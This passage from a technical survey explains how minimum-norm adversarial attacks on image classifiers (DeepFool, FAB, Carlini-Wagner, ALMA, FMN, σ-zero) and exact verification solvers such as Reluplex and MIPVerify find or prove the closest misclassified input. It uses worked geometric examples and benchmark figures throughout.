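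In the one-input example network, with boundary points at 1.2 and −0.8, the starting point determines which boundary point DeepFool finds. From the input, 0.1, it reaches 1.2 in one step and stops at distance 1.1. From −0.3, where the margin is 1.0 and the slope is 2, it would step 0.5 to the left and reach −0.8, the global minimum, at distance 0.9 from the input. Between −0.2 and 0 the gradient is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The published algorithm always starts at the input, so it would never start at −0.3.

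DeepFool can also return too large a perturbation when it moves towards the right part of the boundary. Suppose the margin is still g = 1 − x₁²/4 − (x₂ − 0.2)², as for the ellipse in the previous section, but the input is (1, 0) instead of the origin. The margin there is 0.71 and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.4). The first step lands at (1.866, −0.693), well outside the ellipse, so DeepFool stops. The perturbation has size 1.109 even before the extra 2%, while the true distance is 0.632. Most of the excess is overshoot, since a perturbation in the same direction with 63% of the size would reach the boundary, at distance 0.697. The rest comes from an error in direction, because at that boundary point the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the direction of steepest descent is 0.94, whereas the alignment condition requires 1.

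### Overshoot and misalignment on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured both errors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. To measure overshoot, they used DeepFool to attack 1,000 images on ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. They then shrank each perturbation by a range of factors and counted how many still changed the classification. The success rate fell sharply only at a factor of about 0.9, so a typical perturbation was about 10% too long for its direction. If DeepFool had stopped on the boundary, almost any shrinking would have made its perturbations fail.

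The errors in direction were larger. On LeNet, a small early convolutional network, the cosine between DeepFool's perturbation and the boundary normal was 0.89. It was only 0.14 on ResNet-18 (an angle of about 82 degrees) and 0.21 on the larger WRN-28-10 (about 78 degrees). These directions are still much better than random ones, which typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. A cosine of 0.14 does not mean that a perturbation one-seventh the size would work, because that calculation assumes a flat boundary.

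A line search removes the overshoot by finding where the perturbation crosses the boundary. On WRN-28-10, it reduced DeepFool's perturbation size from 0.19 to 0.16. SuperDeepFool, the corrected attack that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose, reached 0.09 with a line search, so most of the difference on this network came from direction. On one network trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust, most of the difference came from overshoot. The line search reduced DeepFool's perturbation size from 1.36 to 1.13, and SuperDeepFool reached 1.04.

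### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool first runs DeepFool until the classification changes. It then computes the gradient w = ∇g(z) at the point z that DeepFool reached, and applies the projection

z ← x + ((z − x) · w / ‖w‖²) w

The projection keeps only the part of the perturbation that is parallel to w. The new point is the closest one to x on the plane through z perpendicular to w. When z is on the boundary, that plane is tangent to the boundary at z. The projection therefore applies the linear formula to the original input, using the gradient at z. If the new point still has the original class, the algorithm runs DeepFool from there and projects again. Otherwise it finishes with a line search.

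For the ellipse with input (1, 0), the projection changes the perturbation from (0.866, −0.693) to (0.470, −0.900). After the line search, the perturbation's size is 0.635, within 0.5% of the true distance, and the cosine has risen from 0.94 to 0.997. The cosine is still below 1 because the algorithm stops after one projection. It always stops there on the ellipse because the safe region is convex, so tangent planes to its boundary lie outside it.

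On the three CIFAR-10 networks, SuperDeepFool's cosines were 0.92, 0.72 and 0.80. This is a large improvement on the two bigger networks, but the perturbations were still about 44 and 37 degrees away from the normal. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried other ways of alternating the two operations, on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10:

| Algorithm | Median l2 size | Gradient computations |
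|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 |
| 1 DeepFool step, then 1 projection | 0.13 | 22 |
| 1 DeepFool step, then 3 projections | 0.14 | 26 |
| 3 DeepFool steps, then 1 projection | 0.11 | 30 |
| DeepFool until the class changes, then 1 projection (SuperDeepFool) | 0.10 | 32 |

In a paper presented at NeurIPS in 2024, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues reported that SuperDeepFool's median perturbation was a third smaller than DeepFool's, though SuperDeepFool used a little more than twice as many gradient computations. Three projections in a row gave a worse result than one. They tentatively suggest that each projection shortens the perturbation, which can undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

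Better alignment does not help the search choose between local minima. Suppose the input of the ellipse is back at the origin and the search starts from the inferior minimum, (0, 1.2). There w = (0, −2), so the factor in front of w is −2.4 / 4 = −0.6, and the projection gives −0.6 × (0, −2) = (0, 1.2), which is the starting point. The projection leaves every aligned point unchanged in the same way, including the two local maxima.

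The projection moves points that are near an aligned point. For example, it moves the boundary point (0.5, 1.168) to (0.157, 1.213), which is closer to the inferior minimum. Where the boundary curves around the input with radius of curvature ρ, the projection multiplies a small sideways displacement from an aligned point by ‖δ‖/ρ. This factor is 0.2 at the global minimum, 0.3 at the inferior one and 3.95 at the maxima, so the projection moves nearby points towards either minimum and away from the maxima.

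### What the convergence propositions prove

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove one proposition about DeepFool's steps and another about the projection. The first covers two-class models whose gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. It assumes that a boundary point lies within ε of the input, that the gradient has length at least ζ everywhere within that distance, and that ε is less than (ζ/β)². Under these assumptions, the steps converge to a boundary point, but that point need not be the closest one or satisfy the alignment condition.

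ReLU networks violate the continuity assumption at their kinks. The proposition's condition on ε is also flawed because it compares ε, a length, with (ζ/β)², a squared length. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies ε by 255 and (ζ/β)² by 65,025, so whether the condition holds can depend on the scale, even though DeepFool follows the same path on both.

The start of the proof gives a condition without this problem. A step of length s leaves a margin of at most βs²/2. If the search stays where the gradient has length at least ζ, the next step is no longer than βs²/(2ζ), so the steps shrink when s is below 2ζ/β. For the ellipse with the input at the origin, β is 2 and the gradient there has length 0.4, so the limit is at most 0.4. DeepFool's first step from the origin has length 2.4, three times the true distance, so the argument does not apply.

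The other proposition is that, for any differentiable margin function, repeating the projection alone either aligns the perturbation with the gradient at the point it reaches or shrinks it to zero. Neither outcome guarantees an adversarial example, because an aligned perturbation may not reach the boundary and a zero perturbation leaves the input unchanged.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that neither proposition covers the alternation of the two operations. The alternation can fail even when there is only one local minimum. Suppose the adversarial region is a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 3), the input is the origin, and the margin depends only on the distance from the disc's centre. The closest boundary point is (0, 2). The boundary curves away from the input there, and each round multiplies a small sideways displacement by about −‖δ‖/ρ = −2. If the search reaches the boundary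 slightly to the right of (0, 2), it next arrives about twice as far to the left. The displacement grows until the search alternates between (0.45, 2.11) and (−0.45, 2.11), both 2.15 from the input. Every projected point has the original class, so the stopping rule never applies.

A run that starts at the input avoids this cycle because the gradient there points at (0, 2). In a real network, however, the gradient at the input rarely points at the closest boundary point. SuperDeepFool usually finished within five or six rounds in the paper's experiments, so such cycles were evidently uncommon there.

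### FAB

Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, uses both kinds of projection in every step. Let A be the closest point to z on the tangent boundary at z, and let B be the closest point to the original input x on the same surface. FAB computes both within the pixel limits and moves to a weighted average:

z ← (1 − α) A + α B, where α is the smaller of ‖A − z‖ / (‖A − z‖ + ‖B − x‖) and α_max

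Apart from the pixel limits, A is the point DeepFool would move to. B would give the smallest perturbation if the tangent were accurate everywhere, but B may be far from z, and the tangent is less reliable at greater distances from z. The formula therefore gives B little weight when z is close to the boundary. Croce and Hein set α_max to 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 0.05 for a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. FAB also overshoots the tangent boundary, by 5% on the smaller images and 30% on the larger ones, to cross the true boundary sooner. If no valid image lies on the tangent boundary, FAB moves to the valid image closest to it.

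The linear classifier with margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8 and input (1, 0.02) shows the benefit of projecting exactly. After DeepFool's first step and clipping, the margin is still 0.099. Each further step with clipping reduces the margin by only 36%, because only one pixel can still move, so bringing the margin below 0.001 takes twelve steps in all. FAB's projection finds the closest valid point, (0.933, 0), in one step.

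FAB also continues after its first success. Whenever z is adversarial, FAB saves it if it is the closest such point so far, then moves z a tenth of the way back towards x. Repeating this moves the search along the boundary towards x. On a flat boundary, without pixel limits or the extra 5%, each round cuts the sideways distance to the closest point by 18%, leaving less than 2% after 20 rounds. The backward move alone would cut it by 10% per round, and the pull towards B accounts for the rest. At the end, three interpolation steps along the line to x remove most of the remaining overshoot.

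When this process converges in the Euclidean norm, the perturbation is parallel to the gradient at the point where FAB starts its step. That point is a tenth of the way back from the boundary, so the alignment condition holds only approximately if the gradient changes direction between there and the boundary. The small weight on B also prevents the cycle in the disc example. With α = 0.1, each step shrinks a small sideways displacement to 70% of its size, whereas the full projection would double it.

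Unlike these changes, random restarts can take the search to a different part of the boundary. Each restart begins at a random point whose distance from x is half the size of the best perturbation found so far. In the one-input network, the first run finds the boundary point at distance 1.1, so a restart begins at about 0.65 or −0.45, with equal probability. From −0.45, the tangent leads directly to the global minimum at −0.8. The probability that nine restarts all miss it is 1/512. In an image with thousands of pixels, there are far more than two directions, and a hundred restarts sample very few of them.

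Croce and Hein tested the components on an MNIST network trained to resist l-infinity attacks. The pull towards the original input alone improved on DeepFool, and adding the backward move and the restarts improved the results further.

FAB needs the gradient of every class score at each iteration, which takes a lot of computation with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A faster version considers the boundary with only one other class per run, starting with the class that has the second-highest score. Any misclassification counts as a success, but this version can miss a closer boundary with a class it never targets.

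### The Brendel-Bethge attack

DeepFool, SuperDeepFool and FAB all begin at or near the original input, where the gradient may say little about the closest part of the boundary, or nothing at all on models with gradient masking. The attack that Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, propose begins on the adversarial side. In their experiments, the starting point was the closest image in the dataset that the network assigned to a different class. Up to ten halvings of the line between this image and x locate the boundary, to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The attack then chooses each step s by solving

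minimise ‖z + s − x‖ subject to ∇g(z) · s = −g(z), ‖s‖₂² ≤ r and 0 ≤ zᵢ + sᵢ ≤ 1

The equation places the new point on the tangent boundary. (The paper omits the minus sign, but without it the step would double a small margin instead of removing it.) The limit r defines a "trust region" around z where the tangent should be accurate. The distance to x can be measured in the l0, l1, l2 or l-infinity norm, while the trust region is always Euclidean. Standard solvers were too slow and numerically unstable for images, so Brendel and colleagues derived their own algorithm for each norm.

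Without the trust region, the solution would be the point FAB calculates as B. The Brendel-Bethge attack moves towards this point only as far as the trust region allows, then computes a new tangent. It stops moving when s = 0 is the best step. There, the margin is zero and no valid point on the tangent boundary is closer to x. In l1, l2 and l-infinity, this is exactly the first-order condition from the previous section, including the pixel limits. Local maxima also satisfy it, but a search that moves inwards along the boundary will almost never end at one.

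The local minimum that the attack reaches depends on where it starts. On the ellipse with the input at the origin, the two local maxima at (±1.996, 0.267) divide the boundary into an upper and a lower part. With small steps, a search that starts on the upper part ends at the inferior minimum, (0, 1.2), and one that starts on the lower part ends at the global minimum, (0, −0.8). If the search starts in a random direction from the input, it ends at the inferior minimum 46% of the time. Starting far from the input avoids the uninformative gradients near it, but doesn't guarantee that the search reaches the global minimum.

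In the pseudocode of Brendel and colleagues, the algorithm runs for a fixed number of steps. In l2, it came close to its final result after about 10 to 20 queries to the network. Making the trust region a hundred times larger or smaller than its best value worsened the results by less than 15%. Repeating the attack mattered more than tuning it. Using one parameter setting instead of eight reduced performance by about 4% with five repetitions, but using one setting and a single run reduced it by 15% to 19%. Different runs may end at different local minima, which would explain this, but runs that had not fully converged would have a similar effect.

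Scionis and colleagues' 2026 pool of minimum-norm attacks contains none of these four, but it does include an attack of their own that uses the tangent to estimate the distance to the boundary. The attack sets its first search radius from that estimate, then adjusts the radius as it runs.

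## Attacks that adjust a penalty or a radius

A perturbation has to be small and change the classification. The linearising attacks handle both requirements by solving a geometric problem at every step. Two other families use ordinary gradient descent and need a way to balance the requirements. Penalty methods minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss that favours misclassification, and they adjust the weight. Radius methods lower the margin inside a ball around the input and adjust its radius.

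### How a penalty leads to an aligned point

In its simplest form, a penalty method runs gradient descent on

½‖δ‖² + c · max(g(x + δ), 0)

where c is a positive weight and the second term vanishes once the classification changes. While the margin is positive, the derivative is δ + c∇g(x + δ). Setting it to zero gives

δ = −c ∇g(x + δ)

This is the alignment condition, with the penalty weight c in place of the multiplier λ. If the margin is still positive at such a point, c was too small to push the search to the boundary. On the boundary, the penalty has a kink, and the search can stop wherever δ = −λ∇g for some λ between 0 and c. The search can therefore stop at an aligned boundary point only if c is at least that point's multiplier.

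In the ellipse example with the input at the origin, the global minimum (0, −0.8) has multiplier 0.4 and the inferior minimum (0, 1.2) has multiplier 0.6. The table shows where gradient descent with small steps ends.

| Weight c | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0, −0.13), not adversarial | (0, −0.13), not adversarial |
| 0.5 | (0, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| 1 | (0, −0.8) | (0, 1.2) |

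Any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 leads to the global minimum from every starting point. The smallest successful weight does not always do so. The multiplier is the distance divided by the length of the gradient, so a distant boundary point where the margin falls steeply can have a smaller multiplier than a close one where it falls gently.

The right weight can also fail if the search starts in the wrong place. In the one-input network, with input 0.1, the closest boundary point (−0.8) has multiplier 0.45 and the other (1.2) has multiplier 1.1. A search that starts at the input always moves right. With any weight c below 1.1 it stops at 0.1 + c, short of the boundary, and with a larger weight it reaches 1.2. No weight takes it to −0.8, although a search that starts at −0.3 gets there with a weight of 0.5.

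Carlini and Wagner note that for some c the penalised problem has the same solution as the original one. That solution is the global minimum of the penalised function, but gradient descent may stop at a local minimum instead.

### L-BFGS and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Szegedy and colleagues' attack minimises c‖δ‖ plus a loss that measures how far the network is from predicting a chosen target class. It uses a version of L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients, that keeps pixels within their allowed range. Because c multiplies the norm, a larger c favours smaller perturbations. They describe a line search for the smallest c that succeeds, but finding the closest adversarial example requires the largest. They note that the method would be exact if the loss were convex, but is only approximate for neural networks.

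Carlini and Wagner put the weight on the loss and tested seven choices of loss. Their attack also aims at a target class t. They chose the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, or zero once t has the highest score. On MNIST, the quality of the results differed by a factor of three between the best and worst losses. For example, when the target was the easiest wrong class for each image, the chosen loss gave perturbations with a mean Euclidean size of 1.94 and always succeeded. A loss that required the target's probability to reach 0.5 gave a mean size of 5.01 and failed on 14% of images.

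Probabilities barely change near a confidently classified image. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original images for one probability-based loss, compared with 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial examples. A weight on the loss large enough to start the search is therefore roughly half a million times too large near the boundary. The size of the perturbation then has almost no influence, and the search moves in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest. Differences between logits change much more evenly, so one weight can work for the whole search.

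The attack chooses the weight c by binary search and restarts gradient descent for each value. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 weights with 10,000 gradient steps each. They recommend the smallest weight that succeeds. On MNIST, this weight gave a perturbation within 5% of the best weight's result for 70% of images and within 30% for 98%. For the remaining 2%, the attack found a much smaller perturbation with another weight.

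No single weight works for all images. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) plots the best weights that the Carlini-Wagner attack found on MNIST, and they range from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵. Attacks on models trained on adversarial examples often needed larger weights. The multiplier formula predicts a larger weight where the boundary is farther away or the gradient is shorter.

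The Carlini-Wagner attack enforces pixel limits by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w, which can take any value. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, every pixel stays between 0 and 1. By the chain rule, the slope in w is the slope in the pixel times a factor that approaches zero only as the pixel approaches 0 or 1. Pixels strictly inside the limits therefore satisfy the alignment condition at a stationary point. With the best loss, this method and simple clipping gave similar average distances over random target classes, 3.47 and 3.41.

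### Updating the weight during the search

Restarting the search for every weight is expensive. ALMA, the attack that Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, propose, updates the weight at every step instead. It first divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Call the result y. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves y unchanged, so a model cannot weaken the attack merely by scaling its scores. ALMA then minimises the distance plus a penalty P(y) with two parameters, μ and ρ:

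P(y) = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 if y ≥ 0, and μy / (1 − ρy) if y < 0

The slope of P at y = 0 is exactly μ. After each evaluation, the attack moves μ part of the way towards the slope at the current y:

μ ← αμ + (1 − α) P′(y)

Suppose μ and ρ are both 1 and α is 0.9. If y = 0.5, which means the classification has not changed, the slope is 2.125 and μ rises to 1.11. If y = −0.5, the slope is 0.44 and μ falls to 0.94.

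The weight stops changing only when P′(y) = μ, which happens only at y = 0, on the decision boundary. If the perturbation has also stopped changing and the distance term is ½‖δ‖², then δ = −μ∇y. On the boundary, the gradient of y is the margin's gradient divided by the score gap, so δ is parallel to the margin's gradient. A point where the weight and the perturbation have both stopped changing therefore satisfies both first-order conditions, whereas a search with a fixed weight may stop before it reaches the boundary.

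Without averaging (α = 0), μ repeatedly jumped to high values, and the perturbation grew each time. On one MNIST image, setting α to 0.9 reduced the final size from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also raises ρ by 20% every ten steps if it has found no adversarial example and y has not fallen by at least 5%.

On three CIFAR-10 networks, ALMA's typical Euclidean perturbation after 1,000 steps was 0.38. The Carlini-Wagner attack reached 0.40 with about 78 times as many network evaluations. On one of the four MNIST networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 3% of images, while ALMA succeeded on every image for all four networks. ALMA did worse on ImageNet in the l1 norm, where its typical perturbation was 12.10, compared with 7.58 for the radius method FMN, although FMN failed on about 6% of the images.

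Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, propose two attacks that also change the weight as they run. Primal-dual gradient descent, or PDGD, takes gradient steps on

λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ log(1 + exp(g(x + δ)))

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive and add up to 1. It shifts weight to the loss while the classification is unchanged and back to the norm after a success. (The paper's formulas reverse this, but its explanation is correct.) The logarithm is a smooth version of max(g, 0), and its gradient is parallel to the margin's gradient. In the Euclidean norm, a resting point is therefore aligned here too, with a multiplier proportional to λ₂/λ₁.

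The l1 and l-infinity norms have kinks that slow gradient descent down. The proximal version, PDPGD, takes its gradient step on the loss alone and then applies an operation that shrinks the perturbation. For l1, this operation reduces the size of each pixel's change by a fixed threshold and sets any change smaller than the threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.2, (0.5, 0.1, −0.3) becomes (0.3, 0, −0.1). If we ignore pixel limits, the search can converge only where the l1 version of the alignment condition holds, with all the change on the pixels where the slope is steepest.

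### DDN and FMN

Rony and Hafemann's attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), needs no penalty weight. Each iteration takes a step of fixed length that lowers the probability of the original class, then rescales the perturbation to a chosen radius ε. DDN multiplies ε by 1 − γ if the previous point was adversarial and by 1 + γ otherwise. Typical values of γ are 0.01 to 0.1.

On a sphere around the input, the perturbation stops changing direction only when the gradient is parallel to it, with no component along the sphere. The radius then alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One increase and one decrease together multiply the radius by 1 − γ², so it shrinks slowly and the attack tests slightly different sizes. Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in under 10 minutes with DDN, compared with over 35 hours for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

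This argument is weaker for DDN when there are more than two classes, because DDN's loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the original class's probability. The gradient of this loss combines the gradients of the score differences between the original class and every other class, each weighted by the other class's probability. At a boundary point where the two tied classes have probability 0.4 each and a third has 0.2, the third class gets a third of the weight. DDN can then settle in a direction that is not parallel to the margin's gradient.

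The Fast Minimum-Norm attack, FMN, uses the margin itself. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extend DDN's idea to l0, l1 and l-infinity. They also keep the perturbation inside a ball of radius ε rather than forcing it onto the surface, because constant rescaling hinders the search in other norms. FMN sets the radius as follows:

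- Before the first success, ε = ‖δ‖ + g(x + δ) / D(∇g(x + δ)), where D is the dual norm. The second term is the linear formula for the distance from the current point to the boundary.
- If the current point is adversarial, ε becomes (1 − γ)ε or the size of the best perturbation so far, whichever is smaller.
- If the current point is not adversarial but an earlier one was, ε becomes (1 + γ)ε.

FMN then takes a step of Euclidean length α against the gradient, projects the perturbation onto the ball, and clips the pixels to their valid range. Both γ and α shrink as the attack proceeds.

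For the earlier ellipse, with input (1, 0), α = 1 and γ = 0.05, the margin is 0.71 and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.4). The gradient has length 0.640, so the first radius is 0.71 / 0.640 = 1.109. The step gives δ = (0.781, −0.625), which has length 1 and already lies inside the ball. The margin at the perturbed input is −0.47, so the perturbation succeeds.

In the next iteration, 0.95 × 1.109 = 1.054, which is larger than the best size so far, so the radius becomes 1. The new gradient is (−0.890, 1.649). Another step of length 1 gives (1.256, −1.505), and projecting it back to length 1 gives (0.641, −0.768). The perturbation's angle to the closest boundary point has fallen from 30 to 19 degrees, though the perturbation is no shorter. Further iterations shrink the radius towards the true distance of 0.632 and keep turning the perturbation towards that point.

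The same rules can keep the search at an inferior minimum. Suppose the input is back at the origin and FMN starts just above (0, 1.2). When the radius shrinks to 1.14, the search moves to (0, 1.14), where the margin is positive, so FMN enlarges the ball again. The ball of radius 1.14 already contained adversarial examples below the input, including the global minimum at distance 0.8. But the gradient at (0, 1.14) still points the search upwards, so the radius settles around 1.2. A radius method enlarges its ball when the point it tried is not adversarial, even though the ball may contain other points that are.

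### APGD-min

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues adapted a strong fixed-radius attack, Auto-Projected Gradient Descent (APGD), to the minimum-norm problem. APGD adjusts its step sizes automatically, and the new version, APGD-min, also sets and adjusts its radius, much as FMN does.

The step size changes in proportion to the radius, so each step covers a similar share of the ball. At certain checkpoints, APGD-min halves the step size and returns to the best adversarial example so far. Returning there concentrates the remaining steps on one part of the boundary, which helps reduce a perturbation near its current local minimum but makes moving to a different minimum less likely.

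For the l1 norm, APGD-min keeps the original l1 attack's steps, which change only some of the pixels at a time. It also projects exactly onto the set of valid images within the radius, instead of projecting onto the l1 ball and then clipping.

### Changing the start, target, step size or loss

Repeated runs of either family can find different boundary points, and the smallest successful perturbation becomes the new upper bound. Carlini and Wagner draw random starting points from a ball around the input whose radius is the best distance so far. Matyasko and Chau start from random changes to every pixel and then refine the best result for another 500 steps. They report the average perturbation with 10 and 100 restarts on two MNIST networks:

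| Network | Measure | 10 restarts | 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | l2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary training | l1 | 6.03 | 5.87 |
| Trained against l-infinity attacks | l2 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Trained against l-infinity attacks | l1 | 2.59 | 2.32 |

On the second network, the extra restarts cut the l1 size by 10%, so ten restarts had missed the global minimum for many images. The unchanged l2 average on the ordinary network could mean either that the attack had already found the global minima or that all its restarts led to the same larger local minima.

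FMN can also start from an image of another class, as the Brendel-Bethge attack does. The choice of image then affects which minimum FMN finds.

A targeted run lowers the difference between the correct class's score and the score of one chosen wrong class. An untargeted search instead follows the gradient of the margin, which depends only on the highest-scoring wrong class. If another class has the nearest boundary, and that boundary lies in a direction perpendicular to the gradient, the untargeted search may never approach it, but a run that targets that class can find it.

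Scionis and colleagues target the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn and count any misclassification as a success. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% on ImageNet. Even targeting every wrong class would not establish the true distance, because the search for each class can stop at a local minimum.

Scionis and colleagues divided 12,000 queries among l1 attacks according to how much each run improved the results, and 9,300 went to random restarts. For l0 attacks, 5,000 went to restarts, 5,200 to targeted runs and 1,800 to the basic untargeted runs.

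Step size can also determine which minimum an attack reaches. With a penalty weight of 1 on the ellipse, small steps from (0, 1.5) lead to the worse minimum at (0, 1.2). A first step of size 1 lands exactly at the origin, from which smaller steps lead to the global minimum. The large step helped here by luck, since it can just as easily jump away from the better minimum. ALMA therefore keeps its step size constant until it finds an adversarial example, then reduces it to a hundredth of its initial value.

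Pintor and colleagues measured the combined effect of settings and starting points. They ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image and compared the best result for each image with the results of using a single setting for the whole dataset. On an ordinary MNIST network, FMN's median Euclidean perturbation was 1.41 with the best run per image and 1.61 with the single setting. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, the medians were 0.94 and 1.56. DDN reached a median of 0.79 on that network, so even FMN's best runs had not found the global minimum for many of the images.

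### Counting changed pixels

Gradient descent cannot minimise the l0 count directly. Changing a pixel by slightly more or less does not alter the count, so the gradient is zero wherever it is defined. Every adversarial example is also a local minimum in l0, however many pixels it changes, because a small enough adjustment to the perturbation cannot undo any of those changes. The difficulty therefore lies in choosing which pixels to change. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 10 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image.

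Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack repeatedly runs their Euclidean attack, identifies pixels that have little effect on the result and forbids further changes to them. They acknowledge that the remaining set may not be the smallest possible, because the attack never restores an excluded pixel. FMN keeps only the ε largest changes, where ε is now a number of pixels or colour values. PDPGD keeps changes above a threshold at their full size and sets the others to zero.

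The attack σ-zero, which Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, introduce, replaces the count with the smooth function

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to the sum, a change of 0.03 contributes 0.47, and a change of 0.003 contributes 0.01. The slope is steepest at a change of about 0.018, almost 300 times as steep as at 0.3. Gradient descent on this function therefore pushes small changes towards zero and barely alters large ones.

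When Cinà and colleagues removed everything but this function, the attack altered every value in the image, most of them only slightly. σ-zero therefore sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises after a success and falls after a failure, much as a radius method shrinks and grows its ball. The loss is the positive part of the margin, so it is zero once the classification changes, and only the smoothed count then drives the search. This way, the attack does not need to search for a penalty weight.

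On a CIFAR-10 network trained against l1 attacks, the median perturbation changed 32 colour values for σ-zero, 34 for the Brendel-Bethge attack started from adversarial images, and 52 for FMN. But σ-zero does not always find the closest adversarial example. On another network trained against l1 attacks, a fixed-budget attack called Sparse-PGD succeeded on 84.6% of images with at most 50 changed values, while σ-zero succeeded on 82.7%. σ-zero therefore missed an adversarial example within that limit for at least 1.9% of the images.

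## Exact solvers and the cost of proving a global minimum

To prove that a perturbation is the global minimum, a solver has to show that no closer input is misclassified. For the one-input example network, with input 0.1 and boundary points at 1.2 and −0.8, this takes three short calculations, one for each linear region. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a solver has to rule out most of them in large groups.

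Such proofs can be used to test defences. Rerunning existing attacks cannot show whether a defence makes a network more robust or only makes those attacks fail. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied formal verification to small MNIST networks trained on adversarial examples, and concluded that the training had made them more robust to any future attack as well as to the known ones.

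### Reluplex and bisection

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that determines whether any input in a given range produces a given kind of output. For adversarial examples, the range is an l-infinity ball of radius ε around the original input, and the output condition is a margin of zero or less. All the constraints except the ReLUs are linear, so the solver handles them with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs violated inequalities and ReLUs one at a time until all the constraints hold or it finds a contradiction.

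In the example network, the two ReLUs receive x and −x − 0.2, and their outputs are v₁ and v₂. The margin is zero or less when v₁ + 2v₂ ≥ 1.2. At radius 1.0, x can lie anywhere from −0.9 to 1.1. One possible run starts with x = 0.1, v₁ = 1.2 and v₂ = 0, which satisfies the linear conditions, but the first ReLU should output 0.1. Lowering v₁ to 0.1 forces v₂ up to 0.55, but the second ReLU receives −0.3 and should output 0. Moving x to −0.75 corrects the second ReLU, but the first should now output 0. Setting v₁ to 0 forces v₂ up to 0.6, which is the second ReLU's correct output when x = −0.8. Both ReLUs and the linear conditions are then satisfied, so −0.8 is an adversarial example.

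At radius 0.8, x lies between −0.7 and 0.9, and simple bounds prove that no adversarial example exists. The second ReLU can output at most 0.5, so an adversarial example would need v₁ to be at least 0.2. The first ReLU would then be active, and x would be at least 0.2. This would make the second ReLU inactive, so v₁ would have to be at least 1.2, but it cannot exceed 0.9.

When neither repairs nor bounds give an answer, Reluplex splits the problem in two, with one ReLU active in the first part and inactive in the second. In the worst case, it has to split on every ReLU. Katz and colleagues found that it could usually ignore many of them, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more. They tested it on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point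 out in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that a single query could take hours even at this size. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks.

Bisection turns these answers into a distance. Suppose an attack on the example network has found the perturbation of size 1.1. The solver first tests half that radius, 0.55, and proves that no adversarial example lies within it. It then tests 0.825, halfway between 0.55 and 1.1, and again proves there is none. At 0.9625 it finds an adversarial example, so the true distance lies between 0.825 and 0.9625. Each test at least halves the interval, so ten tests reduce its width to about 0.001 or less. The interval often shrinks by more than half, because the adversarial example found is often closer than the radius tested. For example, if the solver returns −0.8 at the third test, the upper end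 drops to 0.9.

Weng and colleagues describe this procedure and call it computationally infeasible with Reluplex even for a small MNIST classifier. It also works only for norms whose balls have flat sides, so Reluplex can handle the l-infinity norm, and the l1 norm with an extension, but not the Euclidean norm.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for such programs can minimise the distance directly, without bisection. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU a variable a that equals 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. Their program is known as MIPVerify. Suppose a ReLU receives z and outputs y, and z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then y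 = max(z, 0) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 then implies z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0, and y ≥ z then implies z ≤ 0.

The full program minimises the distance subject to these constraints for every ReLU, as well as the linear equations between layers and the pixel limits. It also requires another class to score at least as high as the original one. The l1 and l-infinity distances can be expressed linearly. The Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic, which some solvers also accept.

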